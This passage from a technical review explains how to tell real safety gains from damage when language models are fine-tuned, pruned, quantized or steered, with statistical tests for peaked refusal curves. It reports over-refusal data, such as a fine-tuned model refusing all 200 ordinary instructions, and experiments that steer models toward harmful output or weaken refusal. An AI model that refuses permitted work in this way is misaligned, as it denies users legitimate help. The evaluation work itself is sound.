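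*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data, which the original formulas don't include explicitly. Its theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and that the KL limit grows like log *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The square-root form closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy, though, plain log *M* fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

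These results concern intended reward, the general quality of answers as judged by a gold model or GPT-4, and don't show that refusal peaks. A similar divergence can occur in safety training, where refusal of harmful requests is an imperfect proxy for good decisions about both harmful and harmless ones. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, refusal of harmful requests improved greatly while the combined score fell.

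### Early stopping

Early stopping means testing checkpoints on held-out data, which the model hasn't trained on, and keeping the best one instead of the last. If the curve has a peak, this is a way to choose a checkpoint near it. A penalty on KL distance from the starting model can have much the same effect. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made training settle at a smaller distance but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance.

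Many of the fine-tuning curves in this section have no safety peak partway through training. When refusal falls from the start, the unmodified model is the safest checkpoint, and the developer has to decide how much safety to give up for better performance on the new task. The sensible choice is the best-performing checkpoint that still meets a fixed safety requirement. Developers also need to test early, since much of the damage can occur within the first 50 steps. If the learning rate shrinks on a schedule, stopping a long run partway isn't equivalent to completing a shorter one, so they should keep the checkpoint they tested rather than retrain for the same number of steps.

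The held-out set needs harmful requests, including jailbreaks of kinds absent from the training data. The original model must answer at least some of these requests, or there is no room to measure an improvement. The set also needs harmless requests, to detect over-refusal. Wang and colleagues trained one model to answer every prompt with the same refusal and another with a mixture of refusals. Both had an attack success rate of zero, but the first refused all 200 ordinary instructions it was tested on and the second refused 66.5%, compared with 3% for the original model.

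The test set should include both plain harmless prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because over-refusal can be modest on one kind and severe on the other. It should also include ordinary tasks, so that a loss of ability isn't mistaken for safety. The best checkpoint's score is biased upward, like the best score among many noisy copies, so a developer should test that checkpoint again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

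## Experiments that separate a safety gain from general damage

A badly damaged model can't give usable instructions for anything, harmful or harmless. If a safety test counts useless replies as safe, the model's score improves as the damage gets worse. To distinguish this from a real safety gain, researchers have to record more than one measure at each dose and compare the perturbed model with suitable controls.

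### One set of replies, three scores

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. Without perturbation, it refuses 60 and answers 40. After a moderate perturbation, it refuses 50, answers 20 and writes gibberish for 30, and 15 of the gibberish responses contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After a strong perturbation, it refuses 10, answers 5 and writes gibberish for 85, and 20 of the gibberish responses contain such a phrase.

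| | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful answers | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Gibberish (with a refusal phrase) | 0 | 30 (15) | 85 (20) |
| Score 1: replies with a refusal phrase | 60 | 65 | 30 |
| Score 2: replies that aren't harmful | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Score 3: real refusals, all else a failure | 60 | 50 | 10 |

At dose 1, the same 100 replies make the model look 5 points safer, 20 points safer or 10 points less safe, depending on the score. Over all three doses, phrase matching gives an inverted U, the harmfulness score rises throughout, and the strict score only falls. Each score is useful for some purpose; someone worried about attackers obtaining working instructions, for example, should care mainly about the number of harmful answers. But a reader who sees only one of the three curves can't tell what happened to the model.

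Excluding gibberish replies does not establish whether the peak is a safety gain or general damage. Refusals make up 60%, 71% and 67% of the readable replies as the dose rises, which is another peak, but the last figure is based on only 15 replies. The safest practice is to report the number of refusals, other readable replies and gibberish replies at every dose.

### When the most damaged model looks safest

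The next table shows a real case from the baseline measurements by Egashira and colleagues. It compares Qwen2.5-7B before pruning and after each of three methods removed half of its weights. All figures are percentages, and the average covers five capability tests.

| Version | Harmful replies | Average capability | Coding | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 80.1 |
| SparseGPT | 17.3 | 58.1 | 33.5 | 68.5 |
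| WANDA | 22.0 | 57.0 | 37.8 | 63.3 |
| Magnitude pruning | 5.7 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Magnitude pruning cut harmful replies from 7.7% to 5.7%, a difference of about six replies out of 300 that could be chance. It also left the model unable to solve any coding or math problems. The two gentler methods made the model answer many more harmful requests, so the most damaged version looks the safest. Mistral-7B is harder to judge because magnitude pruning cut its harmful replies from 43.7% to 33.3% but lowered its average capability score only from 58.2 to 42.6. Scores like these can't show how much of the drop in harmful replies came from damage.

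Multiple-choice capability tests can also understate the damage. The magnitude-pruned Qwen model could no longer write a working answer, but it still scored 51.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A developer who ran only that test would have seen moderate damage.

In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compressed three reasoning models, tested them with jailbreaks, and sorted the harmless replies into refusals and failed attempts to help. Compression rarely increased refusals. When they discarded most of the attention cache, refusals fell and failed attempts rose sharply. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average harm rating on one jailbreak set dropped from 2.92 to 0.78 on a six-point scale. Its score on competition math problems fell from 46.7% to 20.0%, but only from 88.0% to 85.0% on an easier set, so testing on the easier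 set alone would have missed most of the damage.

Yang and colleagues' control experiment suggests that this pattern is not specific to reasoning models, contrary to their description. The same cache compression raised failed attempts from 10.5% to 26.4% in an ordinary Llama model and from 8.2% to 21.0% in an ordinary Qwen model.

### Requiring harmful replies to be coherent

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful behavior and gave it 313 forbidden requests at each of five steering strengths. They scored each strength by the share of all replies, including incoherent ones, that a judge both found harmful and rated above 50 out of 100 for coherence. For strengths 2 and 2.5, the paper shows coherence only in a graph.

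| Steering strength | Harmful and coherent replies | Share of all 313 (%) | Coherent replies | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 313 | 94 |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6 | – | – |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8 | 63 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0 | 4 | 4 |

Harm follows an inverted U here, so measured safety is worst at middle strengths. The harm rate is low at strength 1 because the model wrote readable replies and almost none were harmful, but it is low at strength 5 because all but four replies were too incoherent to count. Cao, Lou and colleagues caution that the fall in harm at high strengths isn't a recovery of safe behavior, and that testing five strengths in one setup doesn't establish a general optimum.

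At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent replies (63%) were harmful. At strength 2.5, the share was at least 37%, but the exact figure depends on how many replies were coherent. Coherent replies may therefore have become more likely to be harmful even as the overall rate of harmful replies fell by two-thirds.

### Comparing 4-bit rounding with noise of the same size

Coherence and capability scores detect a broken model. If the model still works but refuses more, any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect. Kaya tested this possibility for 4-bit quantization in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

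Each 4-bit model and its original received the same prompts in two settings. In the forced start, the model received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. In the free start, it received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated the whole reply. A model judge decided whether each reply at least partly carried out the request. The table shows the change in compliance after 4-bit rounding, in percentage points.

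| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests: Qwen2.5-3B's rise under the forced start and Llama-3.2-3B's drop under the free start, from fulfilling 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts to 34.8%.

Kaya then built artificial errors of the same size as the rounding error. If *W* is an original weight matrix and *E* is its rounding error, the 4-bit model uses *W* + *E*. Three controls shuffled the values of *E* within each group of 64 weights, three replaced *E* with Gaussian noise, and a mirror-image control used *W* − *E*. In all seven, each row of each matrix moved exactly as far from the original, in Euclidean distance, as it did under real rounding. Kaya also tested half and double the real error.

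| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

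Both real shifts exceeded the average of the random controls, by 5.8 points in Qwen and 9.1 in Llama. But individual draws varied a lot. One might conclude from the first shuffled draw alone that most of Llama's drop was a generic response to disturbance, or from the first Gaussian draw alone that noise makes Llama comply more. The three shuffled draws averaged almost half of Llama's real shift, so the cause of that shift is less clear than the cause of Qwen's.

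The two models moved in different directions because their weights differ, so rounding produces a different pattern of errors in each. One pattern happened to increase compliance and the other to reduce it. Reversing each pattern reversed the estimated shift, although neither reversed result was statistically significant on its own. Scaling the patterns changed the shift almost in proportion. This resembles steering along a fixed direction, and neither model showed a peak over the range tested.

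The errors' effect inside the models is less clear. They moved the two models' activations in opposite ways along the refusal direction, as expected, but some errors that left behavior unchanged did the same. The behavior shifts also came from different tests, since Qwen2.5-3B's behavior changed only when someone else wrote the start of its reply, and Llama-3.2-3B's only when the model wrote the start itself.

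Llama's drop isn't a sign of general damage. At half the real error, the model predicted reference text almost as well as before, yet it already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks. It isn't a clear safety gain either, because refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes, offers a way to check:

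$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(R) - \Phi^{-1}(O).$$

Here *R* and *O* are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. If every unfulfilled jailbreak counts as a refusal, *d*′ was 1.44 before rounding and 1.42 after it. The model became more reluctant but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. (The average share of correct decisions would still rise a little, from 72.8% to 75.0%, because more of the harmful requests were close to the model's dividing line.)

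### Grounding safety scores in capability

With fine-tuning, researchers must also choose which version of the model to test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, so a reported change in safety may come from a model nobody would deploy. They propose choosing the settings that give the best performance on the new task and measuring safety there. To test this approach, they fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, four of which have answers that a program can check, and ran each checkpoint on 1,840 unsafe prompts.

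Unlike in the pruning case, damage made some of these models look more dangerous. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labeled many of these letters unsafe, and the measured share of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Damage can therefore raise or lower a safety score, depending on the judge.

Refusal and harmfulness also fell together in readable text. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on general instructions, it complied more often overall but gave harmful replies less often. This can happen because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe, general information.

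Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the replies next to the safety score. This is a sensible minimum, but a damaged model can still produce replies with low perplexity, because a word repeated endlessly is easy to predict.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, links the two measurements more closely. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin that requires similar work. The attack success rate counts only risky tasks whose twins the agent completes in all four attempts, so an agent doesn't score as safer because it was too weak to cause harm. In a dose sweep, however, the set of eligible tasks would shrink as the model got worse. A fair curve would have to use only the risky tasks whose twins the model can still complete at every dose, and few might remain if the sweep includes high doses.

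### Five checks for a claimed gain

The first check is coherence. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read images, rejects replies that loop, consist mostly of punctuation or have fewer than 15 characters, and reports the share that pass. Simple rules like these are easy to run and give repeatable results, but the length rule would also reject a short refusal such as "No."

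Harmless prompts come next. The Qwen3-4B steering peak described earlier fails here, since *d*′ fell from about 3.1 to 2.0 on the mixed collection.

A capability test should require the model to write responses about as long as those the harmful requests call for. Passing such a test still doesn't prove that behavior is intact. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) compared two compression methods at equal perplexity and reported that the pruned models passed its behavioral test, while models compressed by low-rank factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, failed it.

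A matched perturbation needs several random draws and has to act in the same place as the perturbation being tested. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a change to one layer of Gemma-2-9B with steering spread over all layers. The single-layer change seemed to have more effect when the two had equal total size, but steering had more effect when both acted on the same layer.

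Finally, people should check a sample of the labels at every dose, especially where two judges disagree. In one heavily altered 2-billion-parameter model, Luo and colleagues found that one judge labeled 47.7% of the replies harmful and another labeled 0.8%, even though both figures excluded replies that had failed an automatic coherence check. The measured effect can also be larger with human labels. Kaya's forced-start shift in Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points according to the model judge and 19.4 according to human labels, but the human labels came from a single annotator and the interval was wide (6.0 to 33.4).

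No study described so far has applied all five checks to a safety peak. But a peak that fails some of them can still matter. The matched perturbation tests what caused a gain, not whether the gain exists. If random noise raised refusals as much as pruning did, the pruned model would still refuse more, and a developer could still use it. Greater reluctance alone can also be worthwhile if preventing harmful answers is important enough.

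The strongest argument for a surviving peak is that general damage can't easily produce one. When only real refusals count as safe, gibberish can only lower the score, so it can't cause the rising side of the curve. This argument and a small loss of capability both support the 2024 pruning peak, but it lacks a test on harmless prompts. A collapse at higher doses doesn't count against a gain at lower ones, because the two can have separate causes.

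Safety and capability can also improve together. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school math, harmful replies fell from 27.0% to 8.5% while its math score rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. A loss of math ability therefore can't explain the drop in harmful replies, but over-refusal may explain part of it, because they didn't test harmless prompts. Kaya's half-size error also changed Llama's refusals while causing hardly any measurable damage.

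## How to test for a peak and locate a threshold

Coherence and capability checks help show whether a rise in refusal is a safety gain, but not whether refusal really rose. Several of the peaks described so far amount to a handful of replies. Economists and psychologists also look for inverted Us, for instance between a country's income and its inequality, and have argued for years about how to tell whether one is real.

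### A significant quadratic term is not a peak

The usual method is to fit a quadratic curve,

$$y = a + bx + cx^2,$$

where *x* would be the dose and *y* the refusal rate. If *c* is negative and statistically significant, researchers typically report an inverted U. More careful ones also check that the fitted peak, at −*b*/2*c*, lies within the range of doses tested.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) uses *y* = log(*x*) to show that a quadratic regression can find a peak where none exists. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then more slowly, but it never falls. If the data are spread evenly from just above 0 to 100, however, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at *x* = 80 and then declines. A quadratic bends at a constant rate, so one that bends enough to follow the steep start must eventually turn down. More data makes the error worse, because the quadratic coefficient *c* becomes more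 significant while the false peak stays at 80.

The same mistake can happen with safety curves. The invented curve from the first section stays flat and then drops, with refusal rates of 70, 71, 70, 70 and 15% at doses 0 to 4. The best-fitting quadratic starts at 66%, rises to 79% at dose 1.3 and ends at 21%. The 13-point rise is due entirely to the drop at dose 4. A quadratic fit would find many peaks that don't exist, because flat-then-drop is one of the most common shapes in real sweeps.

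*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a published study of 188 workers that reported, based on a significant quadratic term, that creativity was highest at moderate levels of AI use. But 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point usage scale, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. The fitted decline at high usage came mostly from a steep rise at low usage. When Simonsohn removed the workers with the lowest scores, the inverted U disappeared, even though all the heavy users remained in the data.

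### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, keep the quadratic but test it more strictly. For an inverted U, the fitted curve must rise at the lowest dose and fall at the highest:

$$b + 2cx_{\text{low}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b + 2cx_{\text{high}} < 0.$$

They test each slope separately and accept an inverted U only if both results are significant. In their example, which relates income to inequality in 29 countries, the coefficients *b* and *c* are 2.77 and 2.89 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The slope at the highest income is only 1.85 standard errors below zero. The inverted U still passes, with a *p*-value of 0.033 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect), but the evidence for it is weaker than the coefficients suggest.

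The test is equivalent to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the location of the peak and checking that the whole interval lies within the range of the data. For the income data, the peak is at 8.60 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval from 7.44 to 9.58. Lind and Mehlum use an exact formula for this interval and warn that the more common approximation, the delta method, can be badly off in small samples. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (2009) instead uses resampling to calculate a confidence level for the hypothesis that the curve is an inverted U.

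Simonsohn objects that testing for a peak with a fitted quadratic is valid only if the true curve is quadratic. For example, log(*x*) never falls, but the quadratic fitted to it rises at the low end and falls at the high end, so with enough data it passes the Lind–Mehlum test. He calls the assumption untestable. That seems too strong for a sweep with twenty doses, where a bad fit would be visible, but it is nearly true for a sweep with four or five.

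### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative replaces the curve with two straight lines, one for low values of *x* and one for high values. His published code, *R/twolines.R*, works as follows for an inverted U:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its highest point, ignoring the lowest and highest tenths of the *x* values.
2. Mark the flat region around that point, where the fitted curve is within one standard error of its maximum.
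3. Split the data at the middle of the flat region, fit a line to each side, and divide each slope by its standard error to see how strong it is.
4. Move the split to give the weaker line more data. If the strengths are 1 for the first line and 3 for the second, the new split is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, of the way through the data points in the flat region. Simonsohn calls this the Robin Hood procedure.
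5. Fit both lines again, and accept an inverted U only if the first slope is positive, the second is negative, and each has a *p*-value below 0.05.

Each line's slope estimates the average trend on its side of the split, which is meaningful even if the line doesn't match the true curve. For log(*x*), both slopes are positive, so there is no false peak. The lines must not be forced to meet at the split, because that makes each slope depend on data from the other side and can make false positives very common.

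Where the data are split affects how often the test finds real peaks. An earlier version of the test, in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (2014), split the data at the peak of a fitted quadratic, which was the least effective choice in Simonsohn's later simulations. On the creativity data, the newer version gives a *p*-value of 0.81, which is no evidence of an inverted U.

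Shortly after the test appeared, Yair Heller found a case in which its false-positive rate was about 20% instead of 5%. The data were noisier on one side of the split than on the other, but the test used ordinary standard errors, which assume equal noise. Simonsohn switched to robust standard errors, which allow for unequal noise. This matters for refusal rates because a yes-or-no measure is noisier near 50% than near 95%.

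The statistician Andrew Gelman, who passed on Heller's message, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) that he doesn't accept this kind of hypothesis testing. Even a developer who does accept it needs to know the size of the rise and an interval around it, not just whether the rise is significant.

### What to do with four doses

The two-lines test needs many different values of *x*, but a typical safety sweep has only four or five. With doses of 0, 10, 20 and 30% and a split at 20%, the second line runs through only two doses, so its slope depends only on the difference in outcomes between them. The smooth curve in step 1 is also fitted to very few doses, and the test can't locate a peak between the tested doses. The code also treats every reply as independent, although a sweep normally uses the same prompts at every dose.

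A planned contrast is simpler. Before collecting the data, the researcher names the dose where the peak should be, say 20%. The refusal rate there must then be significantly higher than at both 0% and 30%. Because both differences have to be significant, the researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If the researcher chose 20% because it had the highest refusal rate in existing data, the contrast needs new data.

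McNemar's test is suitable for each comparison of yes-or-no labels on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts whose label changed. If seven prompts changed from compliance to refusal and none changed the other way, the *p*-value is 2 × (½)<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.016. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this test and for Holm's method, which corrects for the number of comparisons.

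Another option is to fit the data with the best monotone curve (one that never changes direction) and then with the best single-peaked curve. The single-peaked family is more flexible, so it always fits at least as well. To check whether the improvement could be due to chance, one can simulate many sweeps from the fitted monotone curve and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

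*Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (Kostyshak, 2017) develops a related test for data with many *x* values. The test measures how much smoothing a curve needs before it has at most one turning point. A monotone curve can also pass, so establishing a peak requires a separate test to rule out monotonicity. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) covers a broader class of tests, in which the researcher specifies the sign of the slope on each of several intervals.

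### The 2024 pruning counts

The pruning study by Hasan and colleagues includes two sets of counts that anyone can reanalyze. In one, automatically generated attacks succeeded on 4, 5, 4, 0 and 4 of ten requests at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% sparsity. Hasan and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.03 for the drop from 4 to 0 and call it statistically significant.

That figure matches a test based on the bell curve, which is unreliable for samples of ten. Fisher's exact test instead counts the possible outcomes. There are 4,845 ways to distribute four successes among twenty attempts, and in 210 of them (4.3%) all four fall in the unpruned group. Including the opposite extreme gives a *p*-value of 0.087. Correcting for the paper's four comparisons between pruned models and the original raises it to about 0.35.

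The result is still not significant in a paired test. Every condition used the same ten requests, so exactly four changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2 × (½)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.125. With only four successes to begin with, this test could not have shown a significant safety gain, however well pruning worked.

The second set is the 5,720 disguised requests from the first section. LLaMA-2 Chat failed to refuse 21, 16, 14 and 25 of them at 0, 10, 20 and 30% sparsity. The next table shows tests of both sides of the apparent peak at 20%. The test in the third column assumes the replies are independent. The last column gives the smallest possible *p*-value under McNemar's test, which would apply if every request not refused at 20% was also not refused at the other sparsity level.

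| Comparison | Requests not refused | *p*, independent replies | Smallest possible *p*, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 21 and 14 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| 20% and 30% | 14 and 25 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

The four counts do not clearly establish either the rise to the peak or the fall after it. A flat line also fits them acceptably (*p* ≈ 0.27). The paired figures show how much information the totals leave out. If the researchers published the label for each request, the evidence might prove quite strong.

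Even the paired test would need a correction, because the 5,720 requests are not independent. AdvBench contains 520 requests, and 5,720 is eleven times that, so each request presumably appears in eleven different jailbreak templates. Most of the 21 failures could come from one template. Pruning might then have made that template less effective without making the model safer in general.

The study's main test, with 2,250 prompts, provides better evidence. If the reported average rise of 8.5% means percentage points and the replies are independent, the rise is more than five standard errors. However, the prompts consist of 225 tasks, each in ten templates. If each task received the same label in every template, there would be only 225 independent observations, and the rise could be as small as 1.8 standard errors. The correct figure is probably between these two. A rise in the main test is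 therefore likely but not certain, and the smaller tests add little evidence for it.

### The best of several scores is too high

Suppose a perturbation has no effect, so the true refusal rate is 80% at every dose, and a researcher tests each of five doses on 100 independent prompts. Each score then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest of the five scores averages about 84.7%.

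| Doses tested | Expected best score, 100 prompts each (%) | Expected best score, 1,000 prompts each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| 5 | 84.7 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| 20 | 87.5 | 82.4 |

The same bias that inflates the improvement ratio in noise tests also creates false shapes. With five equally good doses, the best score falls on one of the three middle doses about 60% of the time, so a flat curve usually looks as if it peaks in the middle. If every dose is tested on the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

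In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) use a common kind of dose search. They first tried whole-number steering strengths from 1 to 5 at candidate layers, scoring each combination on five questions. They kept the one that expressed a writing style most strongly while the text stayed coherent, then searched around it in steps of 0.1. The two-stage grid is sensible, but five questions are hardly enough to distinguish a strength of 2.3 from one of 2.4. Many of the chosen settings did worse on new writing tasks. Subbiah and colleagues attribute this to the change of task, which is plausible, but scores would also drop if the settings had done well on the five questions by luck.

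As with noisy copies and checkpoints, the remedy is to retest the chosen dose on fresh data. Kaplan (2026) applied the same principle to choosing which traits to measure in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. After a preliminary run showed the clearest changes in two of seven traits, he wrote new questions for those two and reported only results from the new questions.

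### How many prompts a dose needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent prompts. In the simplest case, with one reply per prompt, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the difference to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference between two replies. The constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

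A test to distinguish refusal rates of 90% and 85%, with separate prompts at each dose, has *V* = 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175. The formula gives about 680 prompts per dose. If both doses use the same prompts, *V* is the share of prompts that change label, minus δ². If 10% change label, *V* is 0.0975 and the test needs about 306 prompts. If 20% change, it needs about 620, so pairing helps only when most labels stay the same.

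Many of the sweeps described earlier used between 80 and 500 requests, so their flat sections are less informative than they look. In the tests by Egashira and colleagues, for example, harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B went from 22 to 20 out of 300 after 20% pruning. Assuming the two sets of replies are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 4.7-point drop to a 3.4-point rise, which rules out a large peak but not a modest one.

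Showing a peak requires detecting two clear differences, one on each side. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting its difference and the two are independent, the chance of detecting both is only 64%. Raising the chance for each to 90% takes about 910 separate prompts per dose for the same five-point difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

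These numbers assume independent prompts. When questions come in related groups, the standard error has to reflect the number of groups as well as the number of questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula suggests. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and treats the question as the independent unit. Jailbreak prompts can be related through a shared request or a shared template, so running a thousand requests through each of ten templates still samples only ten templates.

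Sampling several replies per prompt averages out the model's randomness but not the variation from the choice of prompts, so it helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, four replies instead of one cut the variance in half, and no number of replies could cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior under study. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

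### Comparing neighboring doses

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, forthcoming 2027) uses a statistical test to decide whether a curve turns. The researchers steered models in directions that weaken refusal, at 18 strengths, and measured an internal refusal score on 200 harmful requests. They counted a rebound only if the average score first fell and then rose between two adjacent strengths, and the 95% interval for that rise was entirely above zero.

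The interval comes from a paired bootstrap, which draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and keeps each request's scores at both strengths together. Each draw of 200 gives an average change in score. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages over thousands of draws. If requests share templates, the bootstrap should draw whole template groups instead of individual requests.

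The rule is clearly better than judging turns by eye, and it works equally well for peaks and dips. As stated, though, it does not correct for multiple comparisons, so a large search can still produce false alarms. Fifty steering directions with 17 adjacent pairs each give 850 comparisons per model. If nothing really changed, about 21 of those intervals would lie entirely above zero by chance, although requiring an earlier fall would exclude some.

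Comparing neighboring doses can also miss a gentle turn. A smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak, so neighboring doses there produce almost the same response. Kostyshak likewise notes that comparing neighboring groups has low power near a turning point. Comparing the suspected peak with doses further away on each side is more sensitive, provided the researcher chooses those doses in advance.

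### A complete procedure

The following steps combine these safeguards. They apply to any perturbation whose dose the researcher can set.

1. Test the unmodified model at least twice with different random seeds, to measure run-to-run variation. Kaplan calls this a null test.
2. Run a coarse grid of perhaps six to eight doses, from zero to a dose that clearly destroys the model. Without the destructive dose, it is impossible to tell saturation from a peak that lies further out.
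3. Use the same prompts at every dose, both harmful and harmless, and label incoherent replies separately.
4. Add doses where the curve seems to turn or drop. Keep the coarse doses in the analysis, including those that don't fit the expected shape.
5. Repeat each dose with several seeds, which means new noise draws, new calibration sets or complete new training runs.
6. Write down the chosen dose, the comparison doses on each side and the smallest gain that would matter. Then test them on fresh prompts, preferably with fresh seeds and some new templates.
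7. Report the gain on each side of the peak with its interval, and an interval for the threshold.

The pattern counts as evidence only after the sixth step, which tests the peak on fresh prompts. This step takes relatively little work because it needs only three doses. If the gain disappears, the peak was probably an artifact of the search.

### An interval for the threshold

The invented peaked curve has refusal rates of 70, 78, 84, 72 and 40% at doses 0 to 4. Suppose a developer requires 75%. Refusal falls below that level between doses 2 and 3, and a straight line between the two readings crosses it at 2.75. The uncertainty in this figure is roughly

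$$\text{error in dose} \approx \frac{\text{error in refusal}}{\text{slope of the curve}}.$$

With 400 independent prompts at each dose, the standard error of the refusal rate at the crossing is about 1.7 percentage points. The curve falls by 12 points per dose there, so the 95% interval for the threshold is about 2.5 to 3.0. If it fell by only 2 points per dose, the interval would extend 1.7 doses on either side of the estimate. The threshold is therefore fairly easy to locate when refusal collapses suddenly, but may be too uncertain to be useful when refusal declines slowly.

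This formula is a version of the delta method, so it works best when the curve is steep and the sample is large. It is safer to use a bootstrap, which resamples the prompts and seeds, redraws the curve each time, and records where it crosses the required level. Some redrawn curves may not cross that level, and those should count as thresholds beyond the tested range rather than be dropped. If the required level is the unmodified model's own refusal rate, that rate must also be recalculated for each resample. A cautious developer would then keep the perturbation below the lower end of the resulting interval, not just below the best estimate.

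The grid of tested doses also limits how narrow the interval can be. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice up to a harmful share of 75%, but it had changed at 90%. The threshold lies between those two doses, and only testing more doses in that range could narrow it down. It applies only to the setting with reasoning on, since the model's behavior shifted steadily with dose when reasoning was off.

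### Why bisection fails

Bisection can locate a threshold in few tests, but only if safety crosses the required level once. It starts with a safe dose and an unsafe dose, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten tests narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

The peaked curve crosses 75% twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. Its endpoints, at 70% and 40%, both fail the requirement, so bisection has no safe dose to start from. A developer who tested only the endpoints would conclude that no dose is acceptable, although doses 1 and 2 both are.

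A temporary dip in safety causes a more dangerous error. Suppose a model is safe at dose 0, unsafe at dose 1, safe again from 2 to 5, and unsafe from 6 to 8. Bisection between 0 and 8 tests doses 4 (safe), 6 (unsafe), and 5 (safe), then places the threshold between 5 and 6. It misses the dip because it never tests dose 1. Some of the fine-tuning runs by Wang and colleagues had an early dip of this kind.

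Noise can make bisection fail even when the curve is monotone. If the true refusal rate at a midpoint is one standard error above the required level, the measured rate falls below that level about 16% of the time. Bisection then discards the half that contains the real threshold and never returns to it. The coarse grid therefore has to come first. If it shows a single crossing, bisection can narrow down the threshold between the two doses on either side of it, with enough prompts at each step to make this error unlikely.

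## Studies that vary several settings, and why one operating point is fragile

A developer who releases a perturbed model picks one dose and fixes the other settings, including the quantization tool, the sampling temperature and the software that runs the model. That combination is the operating point. A refusal rate measured there shows whether the model meets a requirement at those settings, but not how much they could change before the model failed it.

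### The operating window and its margin

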